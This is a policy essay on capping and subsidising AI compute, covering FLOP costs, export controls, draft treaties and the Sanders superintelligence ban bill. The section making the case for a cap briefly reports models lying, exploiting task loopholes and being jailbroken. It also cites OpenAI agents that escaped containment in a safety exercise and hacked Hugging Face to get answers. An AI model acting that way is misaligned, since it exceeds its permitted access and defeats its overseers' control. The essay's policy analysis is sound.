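# Restricting and Subsidising AI Compute: Tradeoffs and Unintended Consequences

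## What compute is and how policy can restrict or subsidise it

Compute is the computing power used to build, study and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. The most capable systems need enormous amounts of it. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues report in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that the compute behind leading AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in the thirteen years to 2024.

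Governments already intervene in the supply of compute, mostly for economic or military reasons. Some policymakers and funders also see intervention as a way to make AI safer. They could restrict the compute that goes into the most powerful systems, or pay for compute for safety research, which aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. But a restriction in one country may let another take the lead, and compute subsidised for safety may be used for capability research, which aims to make AI systems more able.

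### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor that carries out many simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first developed to draw images on screens and AI researchers adopted in the early 2010s. The American company Nvidia dominates the market. Its H100 chip is no longer the newest, but it is a convenient unit because its rental price is still quoted daily. A cluster is a group of chips with connections fast enough for all of them to work on one job.

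The basic measure of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the FLOP that go into a model to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, FLOP per second would be the car's speed. Rules about training runs are usually based on total FLOP, while rules about chips or clusters are based on FLOP per second.

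Training turns data into a working model. In the first and traditionally largest stage, pre-training, a neural network makes predictions about a vast body of text or images, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters (its internal numbers) to reduce the errors. Researchers have found that these errors fall quite smoothly as compute rises. Practical abilities also improve with compute, but less smoothly, and sometimes a larger model can suddenly do a task that smaller ones failed. In the next stage, post-training, the developer trains the model further, for example on specialised material or on people's ratings of its answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) said that post-training typically needed much less compute than pre-training. Developers have since put far more compute into post-training, so counting only pre-training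 now leaves out more compute than it used to.

Inference is running the finished model to answer users or do work. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but a popular model produces answers for hundreds of millions of people. According to Sastry and colleagues, inference took up most AI compute by 2024. They cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90 per cent of its workload.

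An AI company therefore has to divide its chips among paying customers, capability research and safety research, and outsiders can rarely see how it does so. The Amazon figure is a poor guide to how a company like OpenAI divides its chips, because it describes a cloud provider with many kinds of customer. It also does not cover how much research compute goes to safety. The three uses are hard to separate, because the same chips can serve all of them and some safety research also makes models more capable. A rule about training runs does not affect the compute that serves customers. Any rule about safety research requires someone to decide which research qualifies.

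### Why compute is a lever for policy

AI development also needs data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than any of these because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few companies control its supply.

Compute is detectable because a large training run needs thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. Cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, already know which chips a customer uses, how many and when. They can often tell training from inference too, because a cluster that serves customers has constant internet traffic, whereas a training cluster usually reads data stored on site.

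Compute is excludable because chips are physical objects. A supplier can refuse to deliver a chip, and two users cannot both use its full capacity at once, whereas anyone who has the file for an algorithm or a trained model can copy it.

Compute is quantifiable because a regulator can count chips and look up their speed. It is also sold commercially in standard units. S&P Global Energy, better known for reporting oil and power prices, launched daily price assessments for an hour's use of four Nvidia chips in late 2026. Counting the compute used for a particular model is harder. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that no agreed standard exists and that most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, while the European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The same model could therefore fall above or below a legal threshold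 depending on the counting method.

The supply chain is concentrated at several steps, including chip design, manufacture and the machines that print the finest circuits. Heim and colleagues observe that individual steps often depend on a single company. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental of computing power. Chip design may be becoming slightly less concentrated. According to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), Google now sells systems built on its own AI chips and Microsoft has also designed a processor, though both still buy from Nvidia.

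Sastry and colleagues see three uses for these properties. The first is visibility, or knowing who is building what. Governments could require reports of large training runs or keep an international register of chips. The second is allocation, which means directing compute to some projects rather than others. Governments could subsidise beneficial research or, more ambitiously, buy a large reserve of compute and release or withhold it to change the pace of AI progress. The third is enforcement, which means using compute to ensure that rules are followed. One proposal would require several parties to authorise a risky training run before it could start, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorisation.

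These uses are at very different stages. Reporting rules and subsidies exist, but much of the enforcement hardware was still an idea in 2024. The authors do not endorse everything they describe. Several of them worked at OpenAI, and Heim and colleagues themselves call suspicion about that "healthy".

They also warn that a government that can see and switch off large computations can use that power against critics or to protect favoured companies. Reports on training runs would contain commercial secrets and so attract spies. Their suggested safeguards include leaving small-scale computing alone, reviewing the rules regularly, and reserving advance controls for harms so large that nobody could pay compensation afterwards. That last condition would rule out compute controls for most everyday complaints about AI.

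### The instruments

Most measures that governments and funders have tried or proposed use one of six instruments. The table's examples are all real measures or published proposals except the tax, which is hypothetical.

| Instrument | What it does | Example | Effect on the compute available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Forbids training runs, clusters or chip purchases above a stated size | A proposal for chips that can form fast connections with only a limited number of others | Lowers it for the largest developers |
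| Reporting or licensing threshold | Attaches a duty, or the need for a permit, to compute above a stated amount | The 2023 US executive order on AI, which required reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP | Reporting leaves it almost unchanged; licensing lowers it for anyone the regulator refuses |
| Export control | Bars or licenses the sale of chips to certain countries | The US restrictions of October 2022 on sales to China | Lowers it in the target country; may raise it elsewhere |
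| Compute tax | Adds a charge to each chip or each hour of use | A 10 per cent charge on chip rentals above a yearly allowance | Lowers it for those who pay |
| Compute floor | Sets a minimum share of a company's compute for a stated use | OpenAI's voluntary pledge in 2023 of a fifth of the compute it had then secured to research on controlling very capable AI | Leaves the total unchanged; raises the share for safety research and lowers the share for other work |
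| Compute subsidy | Gives free or cheaper compute to chosen users | The US National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to compute | Raises it for recipients |

Public debate often treats caps and thresholds as the same thing. A cap is the strictest kind of threshold, since it forbids everything above the line. The 2023 executive order required developers to notify the government of large training runs and share the results of safety tests, but it did not forbid any runs. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends thresholds only as a filter to select models for closer scrutiny, because training compute is an imprecise sign of how much harm a model could do. That seems right, and it makes a hard cap harder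 to justify, because a cap would prevent a harmless model above the line from being built, whereas a filter would only add some paperwork.

A funder can subsidise compute by giving out credits for commercial clouds, which is quick but sends more money to the largest cloud companies. It can instead fund a public cluster, which takes longer because somebody has to build and run it. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have all invested in public computing resources for AI.

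The last column of the table shows only the direct effect. Chip production responds slowly to demand, so in the short run a subsidy for one group mostly moves chips away from another or bids up the price. Conversely, restricting compute in one place can make it cheaper in another. After the United States tightened its chip export rules in November 2026, The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reported that Asian data centres were trying to sell American customers the capacity they had meant for Chinese ones. The rental price of a newer Nvidia chip, the B300, fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19. These figures come from one startup's index, and the rule may explain only part of the fall, since the price had already begun to slip in October.

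### What a given amount of compute costs

Policy documents state limits in FLOP and budgets in dollars. Converting between them requires a chip's speed and rental price.

An H100 can in principle perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. In practice chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so a reasonable working assumption is 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, or 40 per cent of the maximum. For a job of 10^22 FLOP:

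10^22 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^7 seconds ≈ 7,000 hours

A job of 10^22 FLOP takes 7,000 chip-hours, which is one chip running for more than nine months or 1,000 chips running for seven hours. A job of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times larger and takes about 700,000 chip-hours.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two H100 rental prices for mid-October 2026. Completed rentals from neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, averaged $2.74 per chip-hour on a weighted index. The median advertised price across 36 listings was $3.53. The two measures draw on different data, but the first is closer to what customers pay.

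| Training compute | H100 chip-hours | Cost at $2.74 an hour | Cost at $3.53 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 7,000 | $19,000 | $25,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 700,000 | $1.9 million | $2.5 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | $190 million | $250 million |

These sums cover only chip rental for a single successful run, and exclude salaries, data and earlier experiments. Newer chips also do more work per hour at a higher hourly price, so the dollar figures are only a rough indication of scale.

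The US order also required developers to report any single-site cluster with fast internal connections and a capacity above 10^20 FLOP per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s running at maximum speed. At the more realistic working rate, a cluster of that size would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days.

GPU rental prices can change substantially within months. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the H100 index at $6.62 an hour for the second half of 2023 and $2.80 for March 2026, which cut the rental bill for 10^24 FLOP from about $4.6 million to $1.9 million. But SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 rental rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, and that capacity without a long commitment had sold out. A research grant in dollars can therefore lose a quarter of its value in compute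 within six months, or fail to secure any chips at all. A grant of chip-hours shifts that risk from the researcher to the funder.

### How large frontier AI has become

Frontier developers, who build the most capable models, seldom publish the training compute of their newest systems, so the size of current runs has to be estimated. Heim and colleagues' figures imply that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took roughly 10^25 FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites growth of four to five times a year in the compute used to train notable models between 2010 and May 2024. If that pace had continued until late 2026, the largest runs would now use somewhat more than 10^27 FLOP and cost more than $2 billion at the H100 rental price. This is an extrapolation, and the same article lists reasons why growth might have slowed, including cost and a shortage of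 chips.

Spending on hardware is easier to observe. Observer reports that Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, 110 per cent more than a year earlier. Customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, were agreeing to pay up to twice their original rate. S&P Global Energy's parent group estimates that the AI servers it expects manufacturers to ship will alone require more than 60 gigawatts of extra data-centre capacity by the end of 2030.

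The United States and the European Union each put about $50 billion into chip manufacturing under their CHIPS Acts, and the combined total is less than Nvidia's data-centre sales in that one quarter. Funding for safety research is smaller still. A funder with $10 million could rent enough H100 time for about 5×10^24 FLOP. That is enough for many experiments on existing models, but it is a twentieth of the compute at which the 2023 order required a developer to report a single training run.

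## The case for capping compute

A compute cap would block some harmless models along with dangerous ones. Its supporters accept this because they think nobody can reliably tell the two apart until training is over, and by then it could be too late. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turn this reasoning into a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned for years that AI could cause human extinction. Their main concern is artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

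### The argument

AI systems have become more capable largely because developers have trained them with more compute. Scher and colleagues say that recent advances came "first and foremost" from this growth, although better algorithms also contributed. A limit on the size of training runs should therefore delay more capable systems. Few people dispute that compute was the main driver of progress over the past decade, but it is less certain that it will be over the next. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would weaken if a new way of building AI needed far fewer chips.

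Methods for making AI safe have not kept up. A model's behaviour emerges from training, which sets hundreds of billions of parameters or more, instead of being written line by line by engineers. Researchers cannot say with any certainty why a model made a particular choice. Scher and colleagues point to failures on problems that ought to be much easier than controlling a superintelligence. Users can still word their requests so that a model breaks its developer's rules, and models sometimes lie or exploit loopholes in their tasks. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence in the United States, cited a more recent example, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI's agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment.

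These failures show that present methods are unreliable, but not that safety research will fail to catch up. Scher and colleagues say they do not fully defend that second claim. They think a modest probability of disaster is enough to justify a cap. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. A survey of opinion cannot establish a probability, and most respondents put the chance lower. But Scher and colleagues point out that governments already regulate the nuclear industry strictly for risks hundreds of times less likely, so their argument would hold even if the probability were much lower.

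This worry becomes a case for a cap because of timing. Once a dangerous model exists, regulators have to control everyone who could run it as well as everyone who could train another. If the model can do AI research, it may also find more efficient algorithms that make up for a shortage of chips. If a rule relies on testing finished models, regulators find the danger only after the developer has created it. The timing argument is the strongest part of the case because it explains why a duty to report large runs, like the one in the 2023 US executive order, would not satisfy supporters of a cap.

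Before a training run starts, a regulator can estimate how much compute it will use, because inspectors can count the chips, but has no comparable way to check what the model will be able to do.

These points support setting some limit before anyone knows what a run will produce, but they do not establish where it should be. They also depend on a cap being better than the alternatives. A compute floor would put more chips into safety research, but companies would continue capability research alongside it. Another suggestion is to pause briefly and have AI systems do the safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that stronger ones may themselves be unsafe. They want a halt that could last decades and would end only after safety researchers had a record of success over several years and experts agreed that their methods worked.

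Some people might support a halt without fearing extinction. The paper notes that a halt would also buy time to deal with mass unemployment, AI-assisted weapons and the concentration of power in a few companies. People with those concerns could widen the coalition behind a cap, though they might not accept such a long halt or such a low limit.

### The draft agreement

The United States and China would lead the agreement, recruit other countries, and use export controls and sanctions against any that tried to build superintelligence outside it. A technical body would administer the rules. The agreement's main limits are listed below, with costs calculated at the H100 rental price of $2.74 an hour.

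| What the rule covers | Level | Rule | Approximate chip cost at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | $1.9 million |
| Post-training, including any further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | $190,000 |
| Training below those limits | Above 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | $19,000 |
| Chip clusters | More than 16 H100s or their equivalent | Must be in a declared, monitored facility | $500,000 to buy 16 H100s in 2025 |

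A developer planning a run in the monitored range would first have to report its training code, data and estimated total FLOP. Both American and Chinese inspectors would have to be present at the facility and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. If the model showed worrying abilities during training, the technical body could order a pause. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

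Each country would have 120 days to find and declare all its clusters above the 16-chip limit. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. People could keep using existing models, because the aim is only to stop further advances.

The separate limit on post-training addresses models that developers released before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the open-weight ones. Governments could not recall those copies, but they could still prevent people from using large amounts of compute to improve them.

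The technical body could make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP. This would soften the cap, but officials would have to judge which projects are safe, which counting operations was meant to avoid. The draft also bans some algorithms research, because better algorithms would let developers reach the same abilities with less compute. The proposal would therefore control chips, research methods and some of the work of individual scientists, as well as the amount of compute used.

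Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would lose some benefits of more capable AI, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections could expose commercial or military secrets, and governments could misuse their powers to monitor chips and researchers. They argue that superintelligence would concentrate power far more than these controls would, since perhaps one to ten people might control it. That argument is persuasive only to people who already expect superintelligence fairly soon.

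### Why the limit is below existing models

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5×10^24. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the threshold for their ban below both.

They argue that nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and that setting the limit too high would be worse than setting it too low. They do not claim that these models were dangerous. If the limit is too low, people lose some useful AI and governments can raise it later, whereas the harm from a limit that is too high may be irreversible. They also want a margin for progress in algorithms and data, since developers will be able to build a more capable model with 10^24 FLOP by the time any agreement takes effect.

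The gap has widened since the draft was written. If the earlier estimate for late 2026 is right, the largest training runs now use about a thousand times as much compute as the proposed limit. A government that adopted the draft now would bar companies from training new models anywhere near the size of their current ones.

Some arms treaties have set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads. These precedents show only that states have agreed to such cuts, not that a cap on AI would work. Warships and warheads also belonged to governments, whereas companies own most large AI clusters. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer parallel, because the United States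 had to pass a law in 1998 that bound its private companies.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' capabilities directly, because a compute cap blocks large but harmless models and permits small but dangerous ones. They propose capping compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The monitored range would help a little, since the technical body could study models trained with up to 10^24 FLOP and adjust the limits if those models proved more capable than expected.

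But the draft makes lasting adjustments difficult. The head of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China, the governing council's initial members, approved it. Either country could therefore block a lasting change to a limit that had become too loose.

### Checking the 16-chip limit

Scher and colleagues chose the limit on unmonitored clusters to match the limits on training. They calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins, and about two years to reach 10^24. Their first figure implies that each chip performs about 9.9×10^14 useful operations per second:

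16 × 9.9×10^14 = 1.58×10^16 FLOP per second

10^22 ÷ (1.58×10^16) = 6.3×10^5 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

Scher and colleagues' rate for an H100 is about 2.5 times the 4×10^14 FLOP per second used earlier because they make two different assumptions. They assume that the developer stores numbers in 8 bits instead of the more common 16, which roughly doubles the chip's maximum speed. They also assume that the chips achieve 50 per cent of that maximum instead of 40 per cent, which raises the rate by a further factor of 1.25.

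| Total compute | 16 H100s at the authors' rate | 16 H100s at the slower rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 7 days | 18 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | 73 days | 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 5 years |

The statement is therefore correct on its own assumptions, which the authors call "realistic but optimistic". The faster rate is a sensible choice here because someone trying to evade the rules would use the fastest method available. The draft also counts each 8-bit operation in full, so switching to this lower precision uses up a developer's allowance faster and doesn't make room for a larger run.

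Either rate supports the paper's conclusion about new models. A small hidden cluster could reach the monitored range, but reaching the banned range would take years. The protection is weaker for existing models. At the paper's rate, 16 unmonitored chips would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks. A small group with half a million dollars' worth of hardware could therefore post-train an open-weight model past that limit without owning a cluster large enough to require inspection.

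### How the proposed caps compare

Other supporters of a cap have chosen very different numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and found four that specify limits. One is the draft by Scher and colleagues. The others, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table converts limits on speed into numbers of H100s running at their maximum of about 10^15 FLOP per second.

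| Proposal | Training ban above | Licensing or monitoring of training from | Cluster ban above | Licensing or monitoring of clusters from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | None | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |

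The compute thresholds for the proposed training bans differ by a factor of a thousand, and the outcomes they are meant to prevent cannot alone explain the difference. All four proposals respond to catastrophic risks from the most capable AI, and Scher and colleagues list those of Al Ramiah and Aguirre among plans to prevent superintelligence until the world is ready for it. Al Ramiah and colleagues use the subtitle "Building the Pause Button", which suggests a means of stopping development when governments choose to. Aguirre wants to "close the gates" to human-level general AI as well as superintelligence, yet his threshold is a thousand times higher than that of Scher and colleagues.

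Much of the difference comes from what each proposal allows below its ban. Scher and colleagues want to stop general AI from advancing at all, so they would forbid training runs of a size that companies had already completed. Both Aguirre and Miotti's group would let development continue under licence between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP and forbid only larger runs. Miotti and colleagues would also require a licence for changes that make an existing model more capable, regardless of how much compute they use. In 2025 a ban at 10^27 FLOP would mostly have affected future models. If the estimate for late 2026 is right, it would now affect the largest runs under way.

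Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals both cap training runs at 10^27 FLOP, but Miotti's is considerably stricter in practice because it allows only smaller clusters. At full speed, a cluster of the maximum size Miotti allows would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, while one at Aguirre's maximum would need about 116 days. In a hundred days, Miotti's cluster could complete only about 9×10^25 FLOP, so the cluster limit would restrict a run of ordinary length long before the training cap did.

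A low ban leaves more room for error about which models are dangerous, but it is harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites and other methods can find most facilities with at least 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding them. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. At the slower working rate, these are the times that facilities of each size would need to reach the highest and lowest of the proposed bans:

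| Facility | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 4 weeks | 79 years |
| 100 H100s | 9 to 10 months | 790 years |

A government that set the cap at 10^27 FLOP could concentrate on data centres visible from space, but a cap of 10^24 would require it to track down much smaller clusters. This is why Scher and colleagues need a 16-chip rule and intrusive inspections. Even they expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

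### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. On 23 September 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. Some reports call it the Ban Superintelligence Act.

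The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause work on what it calls advanced AI. Its compute limit applies to the pause. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Training GPT-4 took roughly that much compute, and renting the H100s for it would cost about $19 million. The limit is ten times the threshold for the ban in the draft agreement and a tenth of the level at which the 2023 executive order required developers to report a run.

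The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Licensing would then replace the compute cap, and companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, as well as approval for each model before deploying it. According to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*, the head of the department would have sole authority to define advanced AI through a "rolling threshold". The two reports are compatible if the threshold starts at 10^25 operations and the department can change it later.

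The permanent ban is based on what a system can do, and the sponsors have already changed its wording. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Senator Bernie Sanders's office in early September, included systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The sponsors' press release introducing the bill, which the Orlando Advocate ran as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, referred to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also covered systems able to disempower humanity. The change was sensible, since someone could have argued that the first version covered models already in use. But a developer still cannot know before training whether a model will meet the definition, the problem that led Scher and colleagues to count compute. In practice, preventing superintelligence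 would depend mostly on the permits.

Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that companies could lose their authorisation and forfeit intellectual property. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it. Like the draft agreement, the bill is international in scope. It would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Unlike the draft, it would start the pause in the United States without waiting for China.

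Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, but its prospects in Congress are uncertain. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass when Republicans controlled Congress, and Tom's Guide later reported that it was still in committee. The News International says the bill has gained momentum since Democrats won a majority in the November elections, but it is unclear whether more moderate members will back it. Bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. It would then need either the signature of President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

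## The case against capping compute

People can oppose a compute cap and still believe that advanced AI is dangerous. Their main objections are that training compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, that a cap would stop useful work, and that governments would abuse the power to set it or would set it badly. Some also warn that a rival country could pull ahead or that progress would jump once the cap ended.

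### Compute as a measure of danger

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made a detailed case in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that regulators are measuring the wrong thing. She argued that developers can greatly improve a model while adding little or nothing to its training compute.

One way to do this is to remove duplicates and poor text from the training data, so that a model can learn as much from a smaller dataset and training takes fewer operations. In post-training, the developer can teach the model to follow instructions, or train a small model on the answers of a larger one, which is called distillation. The developer can then connect the finished model to a search engine or other tools, or let it read whole books along with a user's question. The developer can also spend more compute on each answer, for example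 by having the model work through a problem in steps, or produce many answers and keep the best. Hooker cites an estimate that some of these inference techniques bring gains of 5 to 20 times.

Her main evidence is a public leaderboard of open-weight models. The best average score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years. Aya 23, a Cohere model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. This is weaker evidence about compute than it looks, because parameters measure a model's size, and a developer can use a lot of compute on a small model by training it on more data. The better small models were also newer. The scores suggest that the models allowed under a fixed limit get better each year, but not that compute makes little difference among models of the same age.

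Models from 2025 support her argument about fixed limits. If a government had reacted to GPT-4 in 2023 by banning any larger training run, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B would both have been legal, because each took less compute than GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3 took less than a third of GPT-4's estimated compute, yet it was near the state of the art in August 2025.

Her argument is harder to test on the leading models of 2026, because their developers seldom publish training compute. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Washington think tank the Institute for Progress, describes one kind of post-training as a key driver of recent progress. In it, a model practises on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as maths problems. A rule that counts post-training as well as pre-training compute would therefore capture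 some of the gains she said compute rules would miss.

Even that rule would not count inference. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model trained below a threshold might match one above it if it could use enough compute for each answer. However, a model of GPT-4's level might gain little from most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute, and getting past such plateaus takes a lot of research. But if the rule did count inference, whether a model was legal would depend on how each customer used it.

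Another gap in compute caps is that existing models can be fine-tuned with little compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be less than 3×10^22 FLOP, which would cost at most about $60,000 in H100 rental. Even the strict draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow a run of that size with approval, because its ban on post-training starts at 10^23 FLOP.

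Total FLOP also gives a regulator no information about a model's purpose or safeguards. Two models can have the same training compute although only one has had safety training. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a shorter version of Hooker's case for policymakers, compares regulating by compute to judging electrical danger by wattage without checking whether the current runs through a refrigerator or a loose live wire. The 2023 US executive order included a lower threshold for biological models, intended to account for purpose. Hooker notes that one such model had already exceeded it sixfold without appearing any more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also keep biological data below half of the training set and face only the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher.

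The technical points hold, but Hooker and Cohere had a commercial interest in opposing a cap. Cohere built multilingual models, which need extra compute for each language and would reach a general compute limit sooner than English-only models of similar ability.

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that compute is an imperfect measure. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in those first. DeepSeek-V3 is compatible with this view, since it came close to the leaders well after GPT-4 had shown what was possible. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls compute thresholds a key but insufficient tool and recommends that regulators also use capability tests. A rough filter is still much better than none for a regulator with few staff,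 who has to decide which models to examine before anyone has tested them.

That reply works better for a reporting rule than for a cap. A reporting rule works if it catches the leading models early, even if smaller models later match them, but a cap has to keep working as those smaller models improve. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that thresholds give developers another reason to find methods that need less compute. Developers already have good reason to do so because chips are expensive, but under a cap such methods would be the main way left to make a better model.

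Fixed thresholds also go out of date as training runs grow. Hooker complained in 2024 that no deployed model met the executive order's general threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If the largest runs grow by four to five times a year, they will pass a threshold ten times their current size in about a year and a half. She proposes a threshold that changes with each year's models, combined with an index of several risk measures. This could keep a reporting rule up to date, but it would not work as a cap on AI progress, because the limit would rise as models advanced.

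Hooker agrees with Scher's group that nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities from the compute that goes into it. She concludes that no particular threshold has a scientific justification, while they conclude that the limit should be very low. Which conclusion is more reasonable depends largely on how much people would lose under a low limit.

### What each kind of cap would cost

The harm from a compute cap depends on what the government limits. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 50 to serve customers, 30 for large training runs and 20 for smaller experiments. If the government bans large runs, the company can use those 30 units to serve customers instead. Customers would then get faster or cheaper service, though not a better model.

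If the government instead restricts the supply of chips and leaves the company with 80 units, the company decides what to give up. It might protect its training and experiments and cut customer service from 50 units to 30, a fall of 40 per cent. The large training run that the policy was meant to stop would then go ahead, and the whole cut would fall on the public.

A limit on clusters mainly affects work that needs many chips with fast connections between them. The table gives the likely effects on four kinds of use.

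| Use | Cap on training runs | Cap on clusters | Cap on total chip supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Researchers keep existing models and can train most specialised ones, but do without stronger general models | Large simulations become slower or impossible | Groups with fixed grants can afford less |
| Medicine | Hospitals keep current tools; discoveries that need stronger models come later or not at all | Most hospital tools still work; the largest drug-research models suffer | Hospitals and drug researchers compete with richer customers for chips |
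| Defence | Defenders do without stronger models for finding software flaws | Large military simulations suffer unless exempt | Armed forces can probably outbid others or claim priority |
| Ordinary services | Services continue and may gain spare chips | Providers spread work over more sites at a higher cost | Users face higher prices or tighter limits |

A training cap would harm science and medicine less than people might expect, because specialised models tend to be smaller. Hooker found that notable models for biology, vision and image generation had used far less compute than language models. A cap at 10^25 FLOP would allow most of them, while one at 10^23 would have blocked some. But a training cap would certainly block the next generation of general models. Fist and colleagues list faster economic growth and new cures for diseases among the possible benefits of more advanced AI. Any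 figure for the loss of these benefits would be a guess, because nobody has built the models yet.

How much a training cap weakens defence depends on the threat. Companies can use a new model to find and fix software flaws before attackers get access to one as capable. Fist and colleagues think this is much harder in biology, because people's vulnerability to a new virus can't be fixed quickly. A cap therefore hinders cyber defence more than defence against biological attack. Even for cyber defence, the harm is serious only if attackers can get stronger models from somewhere the cap doesn't apply.

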